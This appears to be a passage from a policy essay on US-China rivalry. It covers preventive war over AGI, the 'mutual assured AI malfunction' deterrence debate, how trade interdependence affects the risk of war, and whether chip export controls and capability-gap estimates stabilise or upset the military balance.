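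More credible promises could still ease the more ordinary fear of domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block attempts to build a new AI without that rule. But China would need a way to verify this, and Delaney doubts that Washington would want to accept such a strict limit.

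### Cases in which states held back

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the United States was still far ahead in nuclear weapons. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed a war to "compel cooperation for peace". President Truman rejected preventive war in a radio address a week later.

China's first bomb is a closer parallel. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mention that the United States considered striking the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from government records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested.

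The following year a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. An attack might also miss some facilities and would probably only delay the programme. In the terms of the bargaining model, the expected fall in America's relative power was small and an attack was unlikely to succeed. In September 1964 President Johnson's main advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. American analysts had misunderstood part of the programme, as they had expected the bomb to use plutonium but it used enriched uranium.

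The Soviet Union considered a similar attack in 1969, when China already had a few nuclear weapons. After the two countries' troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. The Nixon administration let Moscow know it disapproved. The Soviets never attacked, and historians still disagree about whether their leaders intended to or only wanted to frighten China into talks.

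In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb a North Korean reactor but feared a devastating attack on South Korea in return. It negotiated a freeze on the reactor instead. This avoided a war at the time but did not stop the programme, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

States have bombed nuclear programmes when the target had no nuclear weapons. Israel attacked reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Such attacks can backfire. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the 1981 attack led Iraq to start a larger, secret effort to build a bomb.

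This record suggests nuclear weapons are a strong reason for restraint. But there are few cases, and none of the leaders who held back seems to have thought the rival was about to become unbeatable. Leaders with a similar fear have sometimes gone to war. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that Germany fought in 1914 because its leaders expected Russia to overtake them. But they did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

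### Would AGI be different?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to attack. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and found that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

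The bargaining model suggests a reason for that difference. Before anyone has AGI, leaders would have to risk nuclear war based on a forecast. A government that has AGI knows much more about what AGI can do, and might use it to attack with fewer losses or a better chance of success. That would make the leading country the more probable attacker, although most discussion focuses on a desperate country that has fallen behind. The American nuclear monopoly is a partial counterexample, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it.

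Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. However, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again, especially if it became obvious that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

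The risk of an attack depends partly on how seriously leaders take AGI, which creates a dilemma for their advisers. The newsletter Import AI points out that officials who understand how powerful AI might become could be more likely to consider an attack. But keeping them ignorant seems unwise, partly because an uninformed government would be badly prepared for accidents and misuse.

At least one prominent American think tank wants the US government to plan for the possibility of an attack. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. But it also recommends a planning exercise on when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes wants the government to examine options including diplomacy,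 espionage, cyber operations and military strikes on data centres, possibly before China has AGI. He adds that agencies would have to consider the risk of a general war.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the proposal to American readers as a call to prepare. The Chinese portal 中华网 (2026) covered it under the headline *鲁莽至极*, meaning "utterly reckless", and William Hartung, an American arms analyst, used much the same words. A Chinese planner who reads about such proposals has good reason to hide or protect the country's data centres, even though an exercise is not a decision to attack and CNAS does not speak for the US government. That would leave American officials less able to tell what China is building.

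### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the temptation to attack could prevent a race. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will not let a rival build an AI powerful enough to dominate them, because the rival could use it against them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, so a government that expects this should not begin it. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already exists among the leading AI powers.

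MAIM would deter only an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance, so countries could still develop AI and use it in their economies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research, which might let one country's systems improve too fast for anyone to catch up. The threatened response ranges from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. It targets the AI project, whereas nuclear deterrence ultimately threatens cities.

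For the threat to work, each government has to know roughly what the other is building and believe that its own projects could be disabled by the other. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to provide much of this knowledge, and suggest inspections as well, perhaps with AI inspectors. They want the two sides to agree on which projects are dangerous and to discuss in advance how a conflict might escalate. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

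Bargaining theory supports part of this reasoning. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied a rising state that can choose whether to build up its power. If its rival would see the build-up and attack to stop it, the rising state gains nothing by starting, so there is neither a build-up nor a war. War becomes possible when the build-up is hard to see, because the rising state may try it in secret and its rival may attack on mere suspicion. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the government justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

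### Red lines and false alarms

Critics doubt that AI development would be visible enough for this to work. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that MAIM in its original form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when the other side crosses it. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack.

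Delaney objects to the obvious candidate for a red line, fully automated AI research, because automation is a matter of degree. A country could add computing power and automate a little more research each month without ever taking a step that seemed worth a war. American companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, and there is no public evidence that China has sabotaged them for it. Sabotage might have stayed secret, but the threat of it has not visibly slowed anyone down so far.

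Delaney also answers this objection by arguing that an unclear line can still discourage some behaviour. Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it probably enters NATO airspace less often than it would if it were sure nobody would shoot. This argument works better for limited responses than for war, since a government might shoot down a drone over a minor violation but would hardly start a nuclear crisis over one more data centre.

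False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Suppose also that spies would notice this 90 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 5 percent of other years. Only about 27 percent of alarms would be real, because years when no breakthrough is close are so much more common.

If a breakthrough would reduce the other country's share by 0.3, its expected loss after an alarm is about 0.08. That is too little to justify a war in which it would lose 0.1, but it could easily justify sabotage that would lose it 0.01. A government that followed this reasoning would avoid war, but nearly three quarters of its sabotage would hit a rival that was not close to a breakthrough. These numbers are only illustrative, and better intelligence would make such mistakes less common. But even spies who knew exactly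 what a rival was building might be unable to predict how it would change the balance of power.

China may also not see a danger that Hendrycks and colleagues consider obvious. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports on Chinese thinking, experts there do not see a great strategic disadvantage approaching. This makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but it also weakens MAIM as a deterrent, since a government will not threaten war over something it does not fear.

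### Could sabotage stop a dispersed programme?

Data centres are large, need a lot of electricity and are hard to defend. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon reported structural damage and interrupted power. But Iran was already at war, and neither host country had nuclear weapons. Stopping a superpower's AI programme would also take far more than damaging three commercial sites.

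Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Unlike a disarming nuclear strike, an attack on AI would not need to destroy every target. If a country has 100 large data centres and needs ten to train its next model, the attacker has to disable 91 to stop the training. That number would rise if researchers found ways to train models with less computing power. Finished models would survive because engineers can keep copies elsewhere.

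A physical attack would be harder for China than for the United States. The United States has bombers and submarines that can strike Chinese targets with conventional weapons. China's long-range missiles, such as the DF-41, carry nuclear warheads, so American officers who saw one coming would probably assume a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, China could therefore threaten mainly cyberattacks and covert sabotage, unless its leaders were willing to risk nuclear war.

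Delaney doubts that the United States could easily escape even these threats. Leading AI projects still depend on a few very large sites. Moving them underground or spreading training over many places would take time and money, and China could use that time to catch up. American generals might also refuse to use a model in weapons or war planning if they suspected, even wrongly, that China had sabotaged its training.

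Past sabotage has mostly caused delays. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran repaired them and went on to enrich more uranium. A delay of a few months might matter more in AI, where a small lead could grow quickly. But if leads do not grow quickly, either side has less reason to attack.

### Would the threat prevent a war or start one?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Mazarr thinks the comparison is backwards. Each superpower was safer during the Cold War because the other could not gain by striking first, but under MAIM both countries would constantly threaten to strike first. MAIM tries to discourage a race by making first strikes more acceptable, although races and first strikes both undermine strategic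 stability.

The threat of attack could even encourage a race. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. A government that believed this would want to hide its project and finish it quickly. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other so anxiously that it could easily misread what it saw.

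Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that governments would threaten sabotage even without a written doctrine, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. This is a good argument for discussing the danger before a crisis, but a less convincing one for building a policy around the threat, because American planning for attacks on data centres could persuade China to plan its own.

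Delaney thinks escalation could be gradual. China might begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show Washington how worried China was and leave time to negotiate. But secret sabotage is a poor way to send a message. American engineers could mistake it for an accident, or Washington could blame the wrong country and start a different conflict by responding. China would have to reveal its role for the warning to work, and would then face more pressure from an angry American public.

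Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of working, by multiplying the probabilities of three claims. The first is that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 percent). The second is that, if so, China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

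The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China would act and the United States would not back down. Some of those cases would end in a limited exchange of cyberattacks, and others could end in war. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that people who think MAIM would probably work should also take the risk of failure seriously.

Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would keep watching China's progress and invest enough to avoid falling far behind, but its priority would be to make its data centres and the rest of society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly emphasises resilience and does not try to slow AGI development.

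Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough lets one country dominate. If that is right, neither side has much reason to attack, and resilience is still useful against criminals and accidents. If progress is sudden, Fearon's problem applies, because the country that pulls ahead could break its promises. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough.

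Resilience and MAIM also require opposite choices about security. As Delaney points out, a supporter of MAIM has a reason to oppose the strongest protection for AI companies, because China must be able to see and disrupt American projects for its threat of sabotage to work. Weaker protection would also make it easier for China to steal the companies' best models, which would give it less need to sabotage them.

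## Does cutting trade make war more likely?

Cutting trade probably makes conflict between two countries somewhat more likely on average. But close trading partners went to war in 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war while trading very little. A government's beliefs about future trade can matter as much as its current trade, and Chinese leaders have been preparing for years to lose some of their country's trade.

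### Three views of trade

Liberal theorists expect the prospect of losing trade to make governments cautious. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, gives a possible example. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China held large military exercises around the island, but its economic retaliation fell mainly on Taiwanese farm exports and spared the chips its own factories needed. Copeland thinks fear of sweeping sanctions was also helping to deter China from invading.

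Realists, who see world politics as a struggle for power with no authority above states, draw the opposite conclusion. Jack Snyder's review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* describes their view that interdependence makes states vulnerable, and that a state may try to escape this by seizing the resources and markets it needs. Lopsided dependence can also embolden the less dependent side. The European Union kept buying Russian gas after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 it bought about 40 percent of its gas from Russia. Copeland argues that this encouraged Vladimir Putin to expect a mild response to the invasion.

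Copeland's own theory, developed in his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*, is that expectations about future trade decide which side is right. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace. If its leaders expect other countries to cut off that trade, the same dependence gives them a reason to act before their state grows weaker.

### When dependence turns from restraint to provocation

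A simple formula captures the idea. Let *p* be the chance that trade stays open, *B* the gain if it does, and *C* the cost of being cut off. The expected value of trade is then

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

*C* can be large because a country that relies on imports may have stopped making the goods itself, which leaves it worse off after a cut-off than if it had never traded. Suppose *B* is 10 and *C* is 15. If leaders think trade has a 90 percent chance of staying open, its expected value is 7.5. At 60 percent the value is zero, and at 40 percent it is −5.

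If the country's dependence doubles, so that *B* is 20 and *C* is 30, the turning point stays at 60 percent, but the values on either side of it double, from 7.5 to 15 and from −5 to −10. More trade therefore strengthens whichever incentive the leaders' expectations create.

A negative value does not justify war by itself, because war might be worse. Suppose a state could seize new supplies by force, but would end up at −5 after its losses from the fighting. It would do better by fighting only if it thought trade had less than a 40 percent chance of staying open. Against a nuclear-armed rival, war might be worth −100, while a cut-off would be worth −15 at worst. On those numbers, fear of losing trade would not justify a deliberate war. It could still persuade leaders to take bigger risks in a crisis, or to try a blockade that they hoped would stay limited.

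### Europe in 1914

The First World War is the standard objection to the liberal view. Shortly before the war, the British writer Norman Angell argued that economic ties made conquest futile. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers, and Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports, but Germany still went to war with both countries.

Copeland's explanation, as Asia Times summarises it, is that German leaders expected rival powers to undermine their trade and wanted to secure raw materials. They had some reason to worry, because France and Russia had high tariffs and many British Conservatives wanted to favour trade within the empire. But British voters had rejected that policy in 1906, and Britain still had free trade in 1914. Even without concerns about trade, German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army and railways, which Copeland stressed in his earlier book, explains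 much of their behaviour.

Gartzke and Lupu defended the liberal view in *International Security* in 2012. They argued that the closely connected western powers had settled several earlier crises peacefully, and that the First World War began in the Balkans, among countries with weaker economic ties, before alliances drew in the others. This argument fits Austria-Hungary and Serbia well but Germany and Russia poorly. Those two governments traded on a large scale and still went to war once each believed its security was at stake.

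### Japan and the oil embargo

Copeland's theory fits Japan much better. Japan had become dependent on trade between 1880 and 1930, when its leaders could expect foreign markets to stay open. In the 1930s Britain, France and the United States raised trade barriers, and Japan tried to take control of its neighbours' resources and markets. Those attempts made it look more aggressive and gave Britain and the United States reasons to restrict its supplies further. Copeland calls this kind of spiral a "trade-security dilemma", a term Hu (2021) also uses in a Chinese review of his theory.

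By 1941 Japan had been at war in China for four years and bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. In July its troops moved into southern Indochina. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, so Japan needed American licenses to pay for oil, and officials in Washington did not grant them. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also stopped selling. Some historians believe that Roosevelt had meant to let some oil through and that the full embargo was partly an accident.

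Japan had enough oil for roughly two years, and less if it fought a major war. Its leaders could give up much of their empire, run out of fuel, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. In December they attacked the United States and Britain, and soon afterwards the Dutch colony. In the formula's terms, *p* was close to zero, *C* was enormous, and Japan could try to replace the supplies it had lost by going to war.

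Japan's own expansion had done much to cause the embargo. The case therefore shows that a government already willing to use force may use more of it when it faces a deadline, but not that trade restrictions make a peaceful state aggressive.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, also trace the Second World War to economic constraints. In their theory, a stronger state can limit a weaker one's investment and growth, and the weaker state may then prefer war even while it is rising. The risk of war is greater when the weaker state has only a small sphere of influence.

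### Is China in Japan's position?

Copeland compares China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for oil, and points out that American policy shaped expectations in both cases. A prominent Chinese economist reasoned similarly in June 2022, saying that China should invade Taiwan to take its chip factories if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

The comparison is weaker in other ways:

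- **Time:** An army burns its oil, but a data centre can use the same chips for years. Chip controls put China at a growing disadvantage without setting a date by which it must fight.
- **Breadth:** Most trade between the United States and China continues, and China has a vast home market and many other suppliers.
- **Retaliation:** Japan's main export to the United States was silk, which nylon was starting to replace. China can withhold minerals that American factories need.
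- **What war could gain:** Japan could hope to capture working oilfields. Copeland notes that a war over Taiwan might destroy the chip plants.
- **Nuclear weapons:** Japan's leaders did not have to consider nuclear retaliation when they decided to attack.

A naval blockade of China's oil imports would resemble the 1941 US oil embargo on Japan much more closely than any export control on chips would. China imports most of its oil, much of it by sea. Chinese leaders may therefore worry more about what the United States would cut off next than about losing any one product.

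### The Cold War without trade

The Cold War showed that rival powers can avoid a direct war without extensive trade. The United States and the Soviet Union never traded much, and from 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The two superpowers came close to war over Berlin and Cuba, and they backed opposite sides in many other wars, but they avoided a direct one.

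Nuclear weapons are the best explanation. Low dependence may also have helped, because neither country relied on the other for vital supplies that it might have fought to secure. The Soviet Union signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1972, but Congress then tied normal tariffs to freer Soviet emigration, and the Soviet Union withdrew from the agreement in January 1975. The agreement's collapse damaged relations but did not bring the two countries close to war, as the formula would suggest when both *B* and *C* are small.

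The Cold War shows that rivals can avoid fighting without trading much, but it offers little evidence about how safely they can cut trade they already have. The United States and the Soviet Union began with little trade, while the United States and China would have to give up a great deal of it.

### What the statistics show

Researchers have also looked for a link between trade and conflict across many pairs of countries. They usually count militarised disputes, in which one government threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most such disputes are far smaller than a war.

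Oneal and Russett (1997), in *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, studied "politically relevant" pairs of countries, meaning neighbours and pairs that included a major power, from 1950 to 1985. They found that pairs that traded more relative to the size of each economy had fewer disputes. Russett, Oneal and Davis, in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, studied the same years and added membership in international organisations, which liberals also expected to reduce conflict.

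Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached a different result for 1870 to 1938. Low to moderate interdependence reduced the risk of a dispute, but extensive interdependence raised it. She found no effect on wars. Her data covered 14,341 "dyad-years" (one pair of countries observed for one year) and included 270 disputes but only 14 wars, far too few to rule out a moderate effect on war in either direction.

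The studies covered different periods and also measured dependence differently. Barbieri used one partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used trade with that partner as a share of the country's economy. The United States looks much more dependent on China by Barbieri's measure, because in 2024 China accounted for about 11 percent of American goods trade, but that trade equalled about 2 percent of the American economy. *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Oneal and Russett, 1999) responded to later work by Barbieri with data from 1950 to 1992 and still found that trade reduced disputes.

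Erik Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that open capital markets, economic development and shared interests explain more of the peace between countries than trade or democracy does. He used data from 1950 to 1992 and measured how freely each country let money cross its borders. Investors may sell when a leader makes a threat, so a leader who persists despite the losses shows resolve, and the other side can back down before anyone fights. If Gartzke is right, the direct investment between the United States and China that collapsed early was more useful for keeping the peace than the goods trade that survived.

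### Does trade bring peace, or peace bring trade?

Trade and peace could be correlated through reverse causation, because friendly countries trade more or because companies avoid places where they expect a war. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) finds that both military conflict and hostility over trade reduce commerce, and that retaliation adds to the losses over several months. It estimates that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk worldwide, half of it between the United States and China.

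Two earlier studies had tried to estimate the effect of trade on conflict and the effect of conflict on trade at once, and concluded that trade did not reduce conflict. *Trade does promote peace* (Hegre, Oneal and Russett, 2010) argued that these studies had left out important influences. One study had not properly accounted for the countries' size or power, and large countries both trade more and get into more disputes. After making corrections, the paper found that trade and conflict each reduce the other.

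*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied changes in trade that came from better aircraft rather than from changes in political relations. Better aircraft made trade cheaper in the late twentieth century, especially between countries with a short air route but a long sea route. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 kilometres, while the direct air route is under 3,000. Aircraft made much less difference between Germany and Norway, where the sea route was already short. The study used data on countries worldwide from 1962 to 2014.

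The researchers found that more trade made conflict less likely and less intense. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of them co-wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that doubling trade between two countries cuts their risk of militarised conflict by roughly 30 percent. The researchers got a similar result when they studied the 1985 opening of Soviet airspace, which shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia.

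If the effect works equally in reverse, halving trade would raise the risk of conflict by about 43 percent, and cutting trade by a fifth would raise it by about 12 percent. For a pair of countries with a 1 percent annual risk, that risk would rise to about 1.43 percent in the first case and 1.12 percent in the second.

| Work | Period | Economic tie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneal and Russett | 1950–1985 | Trade relative to the economy | More trade, fewer disputes |
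| Barbieri | 1870–1938 | Partner's share of total trade | Extensive ties, more disputes; no effect on wars |
| Russett and Oneal | 1950–1992 | Trade, with alternative measures | More trade, fewer disputes |
| Gartzke | 1950–1992 | Openness to foreign capital | More openness, fewer disputes |
| Feng and colleagues | 1962–2014 | Trade growth due to cheaper air transport | More trade, less conflict |

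Feng and colleagues offer the best answer so far to reverse causation, but their method relies on long-range aircraft, which also carry tourists, students and soldiers. The aircraft might therefore affect conflict in ways other than through trade. Their estimate is also an average across many kinds of countries, few of which were nuclear-armed rivals. A government's deliberate cut to trade may have different effects from growth in trade caused by cheaper transport. The other side can also draw conclusions about the future from a deliberate cut, so the cut could be more harmful than the average suggests.

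### A model of the United States and China

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) models American and Chinese trade to estimate how decoupling affects the risk of war. In the model, a dispute arises and each leader privately knows how painful a war would be. The leader who admits that war would be more painful has to make a concession. Both therefore have a reason to understate the pain, and if both understate it too much, the talks fail and war follows. A settlement is easier to reach when war would actually be more painful.

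In the model, a conventional war costs the United States up to 14.4 percent of its consumption. Lost trade accounts for only about 1.3 percentage points of that, and assumed damage to production accounts for most of the rest. Cutting trade still makes war somewhat more likely. If American tariffs raised the cost of importing from China by 25 percent, Chinese sales to the United States would fall to about a third of their 2018 level, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully would fall by about three percentage points. If every dispute had ended peacefully before the tariffs, about one in 33 would end in war after them.

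In this model, decoupling also benefits the United States by reducing the harm a war would do to it. Mayer and colleagues find that this benefit outweighs the added risk of war only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully was already about 70 percent or lower, and then only for modest increases in trade costs. Nobody knows the true chance, but if peace is fairly secure, the model supports less decoupling than a purely economic calculation would.

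The model omits much of what realists and Copeland worry about. In the model, disputes arise for reasons unrelated to trade, so neither dependence nor a tariff can cause one, and leaders do not fight out of fear of losing future trade. It also omits nuclear weapons, which would make lost trade a much smaller part of the harm from all-out war. Trade probably does more to discourage limited steps, such as a blockade or the seizure of a small island, where economic losses could be the greatest harm that leaders expect.

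### When could partial decoupling be safe?

The trade-expectations formula shows why the way governments cut trade matters as well as the amount. The following numbers are only illustrations:

| Situation | *B* | *C* | *p* | Expected value of trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close trade that both sides trust | 10 | 15 | 90% | 7.5 |
| Close trade that neither side trusts | 10 | 15 | 40% | −5 |
| Narrow cuts, substitutes ready, the rest secure | 8 | 5 | 90% | 6.7 |
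| Narrow cuts, no substitutes yet, the rest in doubt | 8 | 15 | 50% | −3.5 |
| Almost no trade | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

Partial decoupling would be fairly safe in the third situation. Each country would have replaced the few goods it could not do without, so neither could cripple the other. Both would still earn enough from the remaining trade to want to keep it, and both would believe that the cuts had stopped. Copeland recommends a similar policy, in which Washington would press China to end unfair practices such as subsidies and technology theft, while assuring it of access to resources and markets if its foreign policy stayed moderate.

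The fourth situation could occur before the others, because a government can announce a restriction in a day while factories take years to build. During those years the restricted country is still vulnerable and has new reasons to expect worse. Gradual cuts with a clear limit would make this period less dangerous. But long notice gives the rival time to stockpile, so officials who want a restriction to work have a reason to impose it suddenly.

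The risk of war also depends on which kind of dependence a government reduces. If China builds up its own supplies of food, fuel and chips, its leaders have less reason to fear a cut-off, and so less reason to seize supplies by force. But they would also lose less from sanctions if they attacked Taiwan for other reasons. Self-reliance therefore weakens both the motive for war that worries Copeland and the restraint on war that liberals value. Its overall effect depends on whether Chinese leaders would be more likely to fight out of economic fear or over Taiwan itself.

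### What leaders appear to expect

China has been preparing for less secure trade since at least 2020. In a speech that year, Xi (2020) called for stronger consumer demand and more domestic substitutes for imports, to make China less dependent on foreign trade. He also wanted other countries to depend more on Chinese technology, which would discourage them from starting trade wars. This became part of a strategy called "dual circulation". CSIS's *Dual Circulation and China’s New Hedged Integration Strategy* interprets it as a hedge by leaders who expected supply-chain decoupling to last.

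Zheng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Xi later described the purpose more starkly, telling manufacturers in Inner Mongolia that the strategy should keep the economy working "under extreme circumstances". Xi added that it did not conflict with taking part in world trade. Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said in China Daily's *'Dual circulation' helping China weather external challenges* (2025) that China would keep reducing its reliance on American technology and the American market. These plans show that Beijing does not trust its access to either, though not that it expects to be cut off.

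American officials now describe a more stable future. In a speech on 10 November 2026, Bessent promised to de-risk and not decouple, and pointed to a new Board of Trade through which the two governments had agreed to find $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction for lower tariffs (Newsroom America, 2026, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*). Nine days later, at a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the board had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship" (Renshaw and Singh, 2026, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*).

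Recent behaviour gives both sides reasons for doubt. Rao (2026), in *Top US and China trade officials hold talks*, observed in September that the two governments' language had been largely conciliatory but that the reality had been harsher. The two sides were still exchanging complaints on a video call on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Keep Official Trade Channel Open Amid Disputes* (2026). The two governments renew their truce for two months at a time, which gives Chinese planners little reason to raise their estimate of *p*.

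Xi's strategy may also lower that estimate by itself. Making other countries more dependent on China means they would suffer more if it cut them off, and American officials cite this danger when they call for de-risking. Each American factory that stops buying from China as a result is further evidence for the assumption behind Xi's strategy.

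## Do chip export controls steady the military balance or upset it?

American chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by months, not years, and have done less to keep advanced chips out of Chinese military laboratories. The controls make American leaders less afraid of falling behind and Chinese leaders more afraid of it. The economic and military arguments conflict here, because a policy that lengthens the American lead can also give China less to lose from a war.

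### What supporters hope to gain

Supporters of the export controls mainly want to slow Chinese military AI. China would need many thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, or to run enough copies of one to search for software flaws or sift satellite images on a large scale.

They also want time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a "healthy lead" over China, part of which it could use to make its systems safe. A developer two years ahead could stop for six months to study a dangerous model and still be well in front, while the same pause would erase a two-month lead.

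Aschenbrenner also expected a clear lead to help diplomacy, because China would be more willing to accept a deal once it saw it was losing. But a preventive attack would also look most attractive at that point. Rendall and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner among writers who think the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. If Chinese leaders came to agree, they would fear the same lead that made Washington feel safe.

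### How controls could backfire

Critics think the controls confirm a Chinese suspicion that the United States wants to limit China's power, as it once tried to limit the Soviet Union's. Each new rule also lowers Chinese expectations of future trade and gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. American and Chinese safety researchers will find it harder to share what they know if one government is trying to hold back the other's AI.

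Controls can also use up the bargaining power they are supposed to provide. Once Washington has cut off sales, it can no longer threaten to do so and can only offer to restore them. That offer is worth less as Chinese chips improve.

Denying China chips also conflicts with using them to bargain. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe how the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip and American chip design software in the spring of 2025, then allowed sales again by August, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. The H20 was as much of a military danger in August as in April, so either imposing the restriction or lifting it was hard to justify on security grounds.

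### How far behind is China?

Until 2026, Chinese models were usually about seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index, and every model that has led it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models reached the same level four to 14 months later.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI scores models as if they were students taking an exam, estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a question that DeepSeek's model had a 50 percent chance of solving.

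DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model did almost equally well at mathematics, but on a private programming test GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek's model 44 percent.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

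In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found a much wider gap in hacking. They tested models on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A general ranking can therefore hide a large American lead in a skill that matters to armed forces and spies.

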